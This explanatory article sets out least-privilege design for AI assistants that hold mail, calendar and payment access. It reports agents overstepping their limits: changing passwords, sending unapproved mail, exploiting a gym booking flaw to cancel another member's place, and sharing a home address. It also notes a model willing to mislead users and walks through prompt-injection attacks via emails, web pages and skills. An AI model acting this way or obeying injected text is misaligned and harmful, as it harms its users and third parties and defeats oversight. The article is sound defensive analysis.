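# Treating AI assistants as untrusted employees: least-privilege design for assistants with access to personal data

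## What an AI assistant is, and what least privilege asks of it

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by calling tools, often over many steps. While a chatbot can explain a train timetable, an assistant with the right connections can also buy the ticket, add the journey to a calendar and message whoever is meeting the traveller. To do this, it needs access to things people normally guard, such as mail, files, calendars, saved logins and sometimes a bank account. During 2026, such assistants went from hobbyists' software to free apps from the largest technology firms, and people have downloaded them millions of times.

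Access to personal data makes AI assistants useful, but it also creates a security problem. An assistant acts with its user's authority even when someone has tricked it or it has misread a request. Many security researchers therefore advise treating it like a new employee who has not yet earned trust, and applying the principle of least privilege. Under this old rule of computer security, a program or person gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. How to apply the rule depends on how an assistant works.

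### The working loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. A second piece of software, the harness, connects the model to its instructions, its tools and a machine. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as reading mail, sending a message or running a command, and the harness gives the model a written description of each one. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the details of the call. The harness runs the matching code and adds the result to the text the model has read so far, and the model processes the whole text again. This repeats until the model answers the user instead of requesting a tool.

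The harness, or a service behind it, also holds the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that prove a right of access. So the model picks the action, and other software supplies the authority to carry it out. The mail service receives a valid token and a well-formed request, much as it would if the user had clicked a button.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a user who wants recent emails about an event found, summarised and saved to a file. For a slightly longer example, suppose an assistant reads a mailbox, keeps a calendar and drafts replies. Its user asks it to find out when the plumber is coming, put the visit in the calendar and draft a confirmation.

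| Step | What happens | Authority in use | New text, and who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness passes the request to the model, along with standing instructions and tool descriptions | None | The user, the harness's maker, the tools' makers |
| 2 | The model asks for a mail search; the harness runs it | Reading the mailbox | Senders' names and subject lines: strangers |
| 3 | The model asks for two of the messages; the harness fetches them | Reading the mailbox | Full messages: strangers |
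| 4 | The model asks for Thursday's appointments; the harness fetches them | Reading the calendar | Event titles and invitations, some of them from other people |
| 5 | The model asks for a new event; the harness creates it | Writing to the calendar | A confirmation from the calendar service |
| 6 | The model asks for a draft reply; the harness saves it | Writing to the drafts folder | A confirmation from the mail service |
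| 7 | The model reports to the user | None | None |

Strangers' text enters at step 2, before the assistant has opened any messages, because anyone who knows the address can choose a subject line. When the assistant changes something at steps 5 and 6, the model's input still contains everything the plumber wrote and whatever else the search turned up. Security researchers use the term "untrusted content" for any text the assistant reads that someone other than its user may have written. Most of what a mailbox assistant reads fits this definition.

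### Why a stranger's text can become an order

The user's request and the plumber's email reach the model as one sequence of text. Harnesses label where the user's words and a tool's results begin, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But this training only creates a tendency, and no built-in mechanism prevents a sentence in an email from having the same effect as it would in the user's request. Prompt injection occurs when the assistant mistakes instructions placed in untrusted content for its user's wishes. An attacker can leave these instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will come across during a legitimate task. As CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out, the attacker doesn't have to break into an account or install anything. An April 2026 AFP report in Malay Mail says researchers at the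 security firm Palo Alto Networks found websites with hidden instructions for visiting agents, including an order to delete a database.

Older software has a similar weakness. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces many software vulnerabilities to the fact that nearly all computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as a program. Websites later suffered injection attacks of the same type. Database programmers found a good remedy, which is to send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because both the command and the input are ordinary language, and the model has to interpret the email to do anything with it.

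Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training models to ignore every instruction that does not come from the user would remove something people want. An assistant asked to summarise a report of a software fault may read there that the fault depends on a second one, and sensibly summarise both. An assistant also learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is text from outside too. They distinguish a welcome adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current assistants have poor information about where an instruction came from, and deciding how far it changes the task takes judgement, which an attacker tries to manipulate.

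Better training is worthwhile because it lowers the success rate of attacks, but even a low rate leaves a serious risk when an adversary chooses the inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, and note that an attacker can exploit the other one per cent. Sending email costs almost nothing, and if each malicious message had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of working, a hundred of them would give the attacker about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore prefer limits that are enforced outside the model and work the same way every time. For example, an assistant can't send mail with a token that lacks that permission, however persuasive a malicious email is.

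### Two old ideas from computer security

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule behind such limits in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on shared computers. The rule is one of the paper's eight design principles, which security courses still teach. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was the military practice of "need to know", under which an officer with a high clearance still sees only the documents that his present duty requires. Their first reason for the rule was to limit damage from accidents and errors. Deliberate misuse was a further reason, though discussion of AI assistants now tends to begin with hackers. Zhang and colleagues restate the rule with its time limit, saying that a right required for a particular action should lapse as soon as the action is over.

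An assistant that runs under its user's own login breaks this rule. The plumber errand needs a search, two messages, one day of the calendar, one new event and one draft. The login gives it every message since the account began, and the power to send, delete and set up forwarding. For most people it also gives a way into their other accounts, since password-reset links arrive by mail. Mail services can issue narrower tokens, each tied to a named set of rights, but somebody has to ask for them. Organisations also grant too much access. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gives two typical cases: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

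Laziness explains only part of this. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare them with the code. An assistant has no fixed job. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to comment on an entry in a software project's issue list, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the assistant open that entry and write in its comment box, and blocks everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, that policy is wrong. Someone or something must write a new one, but the text the model is working from already includes whatever strangers wrote on the page. Wiping that text first is safe, but the assistant then loses track of what it was doing. Least privilege therefore keeps making assistants less useful, and every practical design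 involves deciding how much usefulness to give up.

The second idea explains how a stranger can exploit the excess permissions. Norm Hardy described it in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a commercial computer with many customers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could store statistics on its own use there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

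No part of that system malfunctioned. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. But nothing tied that permission to the purpose for which the operators had granted it. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was to combine the name of a resource with the right to use it, so that a customer could have given the compiler only files he was already allowed to change.

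An assistant with access to a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger can only put a message in the inbox, but the assistant can read everything there and perhaps send mail as well. If the stranger's message gets the assistant to forward last year's tax return, the mail service allows it because it checks only the user's token. If anything, the assistant is more exposed than the compiler, which accepted a stranger's input only as a file name, because it accepts free text that can affect any later step. The agencies' guidance adds that such an attack can be hard to investigate afterwards. In its example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and in the logs this looks like a trusted agent's normal activity.

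### The assistants people use

How much authority can be misused depends on the product. People install OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented one, then connect it to a language model and whatever accounts they like. They can extend it with skills, which are downloadable extensions made of instructions and often code. OpenClaw can use everything available to the account it runs under, unless its owner confines it, for instance to a separate device or a sandbox (an environment that enforces limits on which files, programs and networks a process can reach). In April 2026, according to AFP, the project claimed more than three million users. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, told AFP that he had purposely not made it simpler, so that people would stop and learn about things like prompt injection first. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks thought it "pretty unrealistic" to expect users to build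 their own guardrails, and the size of the user base supports her view. Steinberger has been working with OpenAI on personal agents since February 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*.

Meta's Muse requires much less effort. It appeared in the United States and Canada in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom in November. The Week's *Muse* puts downloads in the first two countries at 11 million, which doesn't show how many people kept using it. When installed, Muse requests access to the user's email and calendar and, to work at full capacity, the address book, bank account and credit card. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the limits.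 A user can let Muse read mail without letting it send any. Muse waits for approval before it sends an email or buys something, a separate security agent compares its actions with the permissions the user has granted, and the model can use a stored password without seeing it. Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in connected mail. If this works reliably, it prevents access to a mailbox from giving access to other accounts. By default, though, Muse connects to the user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if they are in the same Accounts Centre.

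OpenAI introduced its Dots at the end of September 2026. They too run on their own cloud computers, separate from the user's device unless the user connects it. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks through connected apps for things to do, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that it can only read in that mode, which is least privilege in a pure form. A Dot needs the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. By December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports, a Dot could connect to mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft or Apple's iCloud, to files in Google Drive, to health and financial information, and to a directory of more than 10,000 plugins. With approval, it can also fill in logins from the user's password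 manager. That announcement doesn't give the number of Dots users, but RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, and most of its paid plans include Dots.

These descriptions of limits come from the companies that sell the products, and they don't show how well the limits hold under attack. Outside opinion is divided. The Week quotes Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief, calling it "totally insane" to give an AI agent so much personal data. One entrepreneur told CBS News that he lets Muse and a rival agent search his Gmail for receipts, and that within ten minutes he had a list of subscriptions to cancel.

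### What can go wrong

Three kinds of failure are worth designing against. One is manipulation by outsiders, the standard form of which is prompt injection through mail and web pages. Outsiders can also manipulate an assistant through skills. AFP reports that some free downloadable skills contain hidden instructions to send out the user's data.

An assistant can make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Before Muse's release, Reuters reported that the assistant had produced a message containing random bank balances during Meta's internal testing. NDTV Profit's *Meta launches Muse In UK* recounts the episode and Meta's reply that most of the reported problems came from a bug it has since fixed. Other errors will come from ambiguous requests. For example, "Clear out the old newsletters" leaves unclear which emails count as old and which count as newsletters.

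The third is overreach, where the assistant understands the task but goes beyond what its user allowed. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require restarts. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI shelved a more powerful model. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also said the model was very willing to mislead users about its actions, which makes an assistant's own account of its work a poor safeguard against overreach.

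Some twenty researchers studied six OpenClaw agents and recorded about a dozen potentially dangerous actions, from deleting an email inbox to sharing personal information. Their paper had not yet been peer reviewed when AFP described it. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a stranger, a misunderstanding or excess zeal led an assistant to empty an inbox. A filter for malicious text helps with only the first of these causes, but an assistant without the right to delete cannot empty the inbox in any of the three cases. The main attraction of least privilege here is that it works even when nobody knows the cause. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with all enforced limits in place. If the assistant has only the rights it needs for the plumber errand, the blast radius is a wrong calendar entry, a bad draft, and whatever the two opened messages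 might reveal.

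## How far the comparison with an untrusted employee holds

A careful company gives a new bookkeeper her own account, access to the ledgers she needs, and a manager who checks her first few payment runs. If those go well, it may later let her approve small payments alone. Security specialists who compare an AI assistant with an untrusted employee recommend a similar approach. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) writes that companies need to govern agents that have their own accounts "the way you govern people". Clinton is deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He means giving each agent an identity, limiting its privileges, monitoring it, and preparing for harm from insiders, people who already have legitimate access. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,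 also counts agents inside an organisation as possible insider threats.

| Practice for a new employee | Equivalent for an assistant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An account in the employee's own name | A login or token separate from the user's | Logs show which of the two acted, and the user can cut off the assistant alone |
| A narrow role | Only the tools and rights the task needs | A trick or a mistake can do less harm |
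| Supervision | Approval before serious actions, and a log the assistant cannot edit | Someone can step in, or find out later what happened |
| More responsibility as a good record builds up | More rights after a trial, which the assistant cannot grant itself | The user takes on risk gradually |

The last practice changes most when applied to an assistant. A manager promotes the bookkeeper because she has shown good judgement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security chiefs, instead bases wider access on evidence that the limits work. A test in which the mail service refuses a forbidden action is more informative than months of good behaviour, which show little about what the assistant would do if it opened a hostile email.

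### The invoice and the unexpected renewal

OpenAI's guide illustrates the comparison with three ways of handling a company's invoices. An employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, then decides whether to pay it or ask someone. Ordinary software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent can read the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools, and continue when information is missing.

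Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee sees that renewing it would be a new commitment for the company and asks a manager. The software has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with its task and try to pay. If the supplier is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit, every technical check succeeds, even though renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

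The agent can therefore renew the subscription without being authorised to do so. The checks confirm that the credential is valid and the payment is below the limit, but authority depends on whether the renewal is part of the task, which they do not test. The employee judges this from her general understanding of her job. The software does not need to make this judgement, because its developers decided in advance everything it can do. An agent has the software's access and speed and some of the employee's freedom to improvise, but it cannot reliably tell which actions its job includes.

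OpenAI recommends tying the agent's authority to its task and adding an independent approval step, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person for approval. This requires something outside the model to recognise new commitments, which a payment limit can't do. A company could instead have its payment system reject any payment that doesn't match an approved purchase order. Private correspondence is harder to control. An assistant with permission to send mail can confirm a plumber's visit or accept his quote for a new boiler, and the mail service handles both as ordinary messages.

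### Overreach at Meta and at an Australian gym

Muse had the codename Hatch while Meta's employees tested it. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* described those tests shortly before the September launch, and Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* summarises the incidents. An employee reported in August that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without consent. In another test it moved travel points into a hotel company's account instead of doing the expected task, and in a third it directed an employee to a scam website to place an order. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026) adds that Hatch sent an email after a tester had told it to clear the message first, an instruction that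 evidently nothing enforced.

Both summaries rely on the same original article, so they don't confirm each other. Meta has confirmed less, and its launch announcement (Meta, 2026) mentions none of these incidents, though Muse's approval step and hidden passwords would address several of them. According to The Standard's *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, Meta vice president Vishal Shah told Reuters that the company had delayed the product in April to make it more secure, and that it now met "the minimum bar". Reuters had also seen internal posts from the week of the launch. In one, an employee described how the assistant, when asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Meta didn't respond to questions about specific incidents in the posts.

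There is better evidence for an incident after the launch, because outsiders reproduced it. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to it. Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps and took the text of Signal messages from the phone's notifications, which it had permission to see from its initial setup. An iPhone blocked the same request. Meta's spokesperson called the cases Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. That may be literally true, but someone who allows an app to see notifications also enables it to read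 private messages, perhaps without meaning to.

In the Australian case, a man named Andrew asked his assistant for a place in a popular morning fitness class. Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the report by ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster. Andrew was running a Claude model through OpenClaw, according to the Australian security organisation AUSCERT (2026). The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, by months in the ABC's account and by weeks in AUSCERT's.

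Later Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. In the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the assistant replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tried this on the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third, and that it could not put the other person back. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) instead says that Andrew asked it to move him up. Asking whether something is possible is not yet asking for it, and most human assistants would have answered the question or called the gym.

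Andrew had let the assistant use his account. The gym's software allowed members to cancel other people's places, which the gym never intended. The waiting-list incident therefore involved a security flaw as well as legitimate access, whereas the Hatch password change needed only access that the employee had granted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) treated the gym report as an example of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Centre advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review the agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

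### Where the comparison fails

A fraudster who writes to an employee usually has to pose as the boss, because the employee knows whose orders count. An assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's message even if the stranger doesn't pose as anyone. According to Shopifreaks, Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read. People fall for fraudulent emails too, so this is a difference of degree, but it means a trial period establishes less about an assistant than about an employee. An employee's loyalty rarely changes in the middle of a task, whereas an assistant can start a task working for its user and finish it working for an attacker because of one message it opened.

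An assistant is harder to supervise than an employee because it acts faster. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. An assistant that took one action every ten seconds would take nearly 580,000 in that time. A weekly review might catch a careless bookkeeper early but could come far too late for an assistant. Actions that nobody can reverse therefore have to be checked before the assistant takes them.

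Employees also have personal reasons to behave well that an agent lacks. Sandra Matz, who studies psychology and computer science at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that people keep confidences partly because they would feel guilt or shame if they broke them. She said developers can train an agent to respect trust, but it may still violate that trust because it has no guilt. An agent also has no job to lose, and the user can't sue it. Douglas Wood, a technology lawyer, told CBS News that a user who gives an agent a credit card makes it an authorised user, and that the card issuer will argue that the user approved whatever it buys. The user can only cut the agent off after the money has gone. The Straits Times reports that Meta's terms of service likewise make users responsible for what Muse does.

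Guilt is only a partial safeguard among people. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and companies that require two signatures on a large payment already guard against employees who feel none. Matz's point supports giving an assistant the controls that companies designed for staff they can't vouch for, without the informal trust that usually goes with them.

Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the comparison more weight. He told CBS News that handing administrative work to an agent carries risks similar to those of hiring a personal assistant. An employer trusts a human assistant with some authority because they have built a relationship, which they maintain by talking and by the employer asking for the reasoning behind decisions. He thinks people should do the same with agents, and suggests asking them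 for a plain-language summary of how they did a task. The gym case partly supports this, since Andrew learned about the cancelled reservation from the assistant itself. But he learned too late to help the other gym member, and an assistant that a stranger has manipulated may give a misleading summary. Fredrikson gives his own agents a fair bit of autonomy and watches them closely with tools his company builds, rather than relying on summaries.

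The comparison is weakest when an assistant runs as many copies. If a bookkeeper misunderstands a rule, the company has one person to correct, but all copies of an assistant that run on the same model are likely to share the same weakness. An attacker who finds a message that works on one copy can send it to the rest. Axios makes the related point that the consequences of each loophole multiply when billions of agents act for people.

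A supplier can also replace the model behind an assistant that has earned a good record. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helps staff respond to technical failures. It could read system logs, post in the company's Slack chat and draft a report. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from the model Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Immediately afterwards, the agent requested a fix from another agent that could write code, which it had not done before. It did so because it had found the cause of a failure and detected that no human had arrived yet. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation between agents regularly.

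The episode turned out well, but the first agent, which had no permission to change code, got a change written by asking another agent that did. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions rather than rely on a belief about what today's model can do. In the employee comparison, changing the model is like giving a new hire the previous employee's badge, because the new model keeps the access but the good record belongs to the old one.

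In other respects an assistant is easier to restrict than a person. A bookkeeper would probably resign if she had to request access again every morning and her employer recorded every keystroke, but a user can revoke an assistant's access after each task without offending anyone. Managers trust staff beyond what they can check partly because constant checking takes a lot of work and partly because it is insulting, and only the first reason applies to an assistant.

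### Other ways to describe an assistant

Microsoft advises treating an agent of this kind as untrusted code. People run such code on a machine where it can reach nothing of value, and they don't give it more access for good behavior as they might with an employee. Treating the agent this way is a safer starting point if it installs skills and runs commands. The approach gives less guidance once the assistant holds a token for a real mailbox, because isolating the machine does not limit what the token allows at the mail service.

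*AI Agents Security*, by the software developer Ayende Rahien, considers the problem from the side of a service, such as an online shop that adds an agent to its website. It compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a prison, which lets the lawyer in without assuming that the lawyer is on its side. The shop should treat the agent as an outside party with exactly the rights of the customer it serves. The agent can read that customer's invoices and the public catalogue, and it can change things only through an interface that applies the shop's usual rules. If a customer tells the agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the lookup fails because the agent has no access to them. A booking system built this way would have refused to cancel the other gym member's place.

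Rahien claims that such an agent can do no damage that the user couldn't do alone. A reader objected in the comments that it can still do damage the user never would, for instance if hidden instructions made it buy gift cards for a criminal. Rahien agreed that this is a problem, but separated risks to the user from risks to the system. He wrote that when a grandmother buys gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson, the problem is hers and not her bank's, but that the bank would have a problem if the caller fooled a teller. The owner of a mailbox is in the grandmother's position. An assistant with all of the user's rights could lose everything in the account, so a personal assistant should have fewer.

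OpenAI's guide argues for a third description, in which the agent is a non-human identity, tied to a user but distinct from staff identities. An access request should then establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify this. An assistant that logs in as its user leaves most of these questions unanswered. If it sends an unwise message, the mail service records only that the user sent it. A separate identity makes it possible to give the assistant different rights, trace its actions, and suspend it while the user keeps working.

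At Anthropic, Clinton places agents on a range between two kinds of identity. At one end, an agent has a service account, which belongs to no person and has only the privileges it needs for a single job. The agent that handles technical failures is an example. At the other end, an agent uses the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and is accountable for the result. He considers the middle the most troublesome, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching and it becomes unclear who is accountable.

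Consumer assistants that keep working after their users close the app fall between a service account and an employee's own tool. An assistant that reads a mailbox and drafts replies overnight acts for one person, as an employee's tool does, but nobody is watching it work. Its owner can make it more like a service account by giving it its own credentials and a short list of permitted actions, or more like an employee's tool by letting it work only while the owner watches, which loses much of the convenience.

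## Deciding which tasks and data to hand over

Someone has to write the short list of actions an assistant is allowed to take before the owner can grant them and give the assistant its own credentials. This comes before choosing a machine or account, because access the assistant never receives doesn't need protecting. The work has four steps and fits on a sheet of paper. The first step is to write down the task. The second is to list the data and actions it needs, and the third is to list whose text the assistant will read along the way. The fourth is to work out the worst outcome the assistant could bring about and whether the owner could undo it.

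### From a task to a list of rights

"Help me with my email" is too vague to count as a task, since almost any permission could help with email. "Put appointments with tradespeople, the dentist and the school in the calendar, and draft a confirmation for each" is specific enough to show that the assistant doesn't need to delete anything or read letters from the bank.

Some tasks don't need an assistant. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre in May 2026, advises organisations to first consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, an ordinary mailbox filter can move newsletters to a folder, and it does the same thing whatever a newsletter contains.

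The list of data and actions should be based on the written task, not on what a service bundles together. The agencies give the example of a company that lets an agent change files across the whole system so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. A list based on the task would have left out deleting logs, since installing updates doesn't require it. For each right on the list, the owner can ask which part of the task would fail without it, and remove the right if no part would.

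When people list whose text the assistant will read, they tend to name the senders they expect and forget strangers. Even an expected sender may attach a document containing passages by people the sender has never met. OpenAI advises companies to trace how such text could lead to a serious action and to find the independent limit between the two. If there isn't one, the owner should give the assistant fewer rights or add a limit.

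### The worst outcome the assistant could complete

OpenAI's guide defines three measures for the last step. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. Its "blast radius" is the harm that the enforced limits still allow. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed.

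Suppose an assistant can read a whole mailbox and write replies, but the owner has to approve each one before it is sent. If email is its only way to communicate, the most it can do without approval is write a draft. OpenAI describes a similar case, an agent that summarises customer records and drafts responses, and warns that approval before sending doesn't undo the reading or close other routes by which the data could leave. If the mailbox assistant can also open web pages, it could disclose a message that way without the owner's approval.

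It is easy to misjudge what an assistant can complete. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, uses Instinct, a personal assistant made by the startup Spear Street Technology. As she recounts in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, she had returned a swimsuit and asked the assistant to suggest alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but an email confirming the purchase arrived anyway, and she couldn't cancel the order. Credit card payments trigger an approval link, she explained, and this purchase used store credit. She had thought that the approval step covered buying, when it covered only one way of paying. An owner trying to find such a gap in advance would have to list everything the assistant can spend, including vouchers and loyalty points. (In one of Meta's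 Hatch tests, the assistant gave away travel points.)

Whether the owner can undo an outcome matters as much as its size. The owner can delete a wrong calendar entry, and many mail services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that Instinct had sent an email in her name before showing it to her, according to *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, a November 2026 report in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. The message was ordinary, but she had expected to see it first, and she disconnected her mail.

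Even read access can be hard to reverse. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and received a summary of her emails three hours later. The assistant had kept copies so that it could search them. The most recent email it had copied dated from before the disconnection, so this doesn't show that Instinct could still get into her Gmail. Al Bayan reports that under a privacy policy updated on 17 November, the company stops using and keeping data that came directly from Google Workspace once the user disconnects it, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may remain until the user separately requests its deletion. In KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information says there is "no taking back"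 what an agent has already seen. A user deciding what to connect should therefore assume that the provider may keep whatever the assistant can read.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

The worst outcome can be hard to imagine, but two published tests help by naming the combinations that attackers exploit. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination lethal because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the assistant collect private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

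The outside channel is the easiest to overlook. Email is an obvious one, but loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click also counts, because the web address can contain the stolen data. A calendar can also be a channel, since many calendar services email the guests an assistant adds to an event.

Willison lists more than a dozen products affected by this type of attack between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers fixed almost all of the problems promptly, usually by blocking the channel to the outside, which is some evidence that this channel is the most practical of the three to remove. But people who combine tools from several makers can't count on such a fix, because none of the makers controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

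The same combination can cause harm even without an attacker. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. KSL reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address when he asked where to collect the keyboard. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse told him from Robb's account that Robb was there. Muse did all this without Robb's knowledge. Meta later told Robb that the permissions he granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile covered sharing his address.

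Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader test, which its developers based partly on Willison's. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

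An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. It needs at least some supervision, such as a person's approval. A session here means a period of work during which the same text stays in the model's context. An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the open web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private system.

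Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The bot's developers can let it process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. They can run it in a test environment with no private data. Or they can let it read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Accepting mail only from friends still leaves a risk, because an attacker may have taken over a friend's account, and friends forward strangers' messages. A bot confined to a test environment is of no use to the mailbox's owner. The practical choice for a personal mailbox is to restrict what the bot can send.

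Willison's test covers only data theft, so its third element is a way to send data out. Meta's also covers actions such as deleting files or placing orders, which can harm the owner even if no data leaves. Adding a calendar entry without guests doesn't count as Willison's third element, because it sends nothing to an outsider, but it counts as a change of state under Meta's test.

An assistant with only two of the properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the diagram that accompanies Meta's rule, which labels each overlap of two circles "Safe" and the centre "Danger". The case of Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, is a counterexample. Mint reports that he had given one Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and kept a second agent for his company's Slack. The personal agent confused two chat groups with similar names and posted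 his balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills where his employees could see them. Nothing in Mac's account suggests that a stranger's text played any part; private data, a way to communicate and an ambiguous instruction were enough.

The other pairs can do harm too. An assistant that reads strangers' text and can post under its owner's name could spread a scam without access to any private information about the owner. An assistant that reads strangers' text and private mail but cannot take any action can still give its owner a misleading summary, perhaps replacing the bank's phone number with a fraudster's, which the owner may then call.

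Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and as a supplement to least privilege, which is a narrower claim than the diagram suggests. It says the rule is not sufficient against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule works best as a quick first check. An assistant with all three properties and no supervision needs redesigning, and the owner of an assistant with only two still needs to think through the worst outcome.

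### Why a mailbox is worth more than its contents

Most online services will email a reset link or code to someone who has forgotten a password. Anyone who knows the account owner's email address can request one, and the service then lets in whoever opens the message. Old receipts and welcome messages also show an intruder which accounts the owner has registered with that address.

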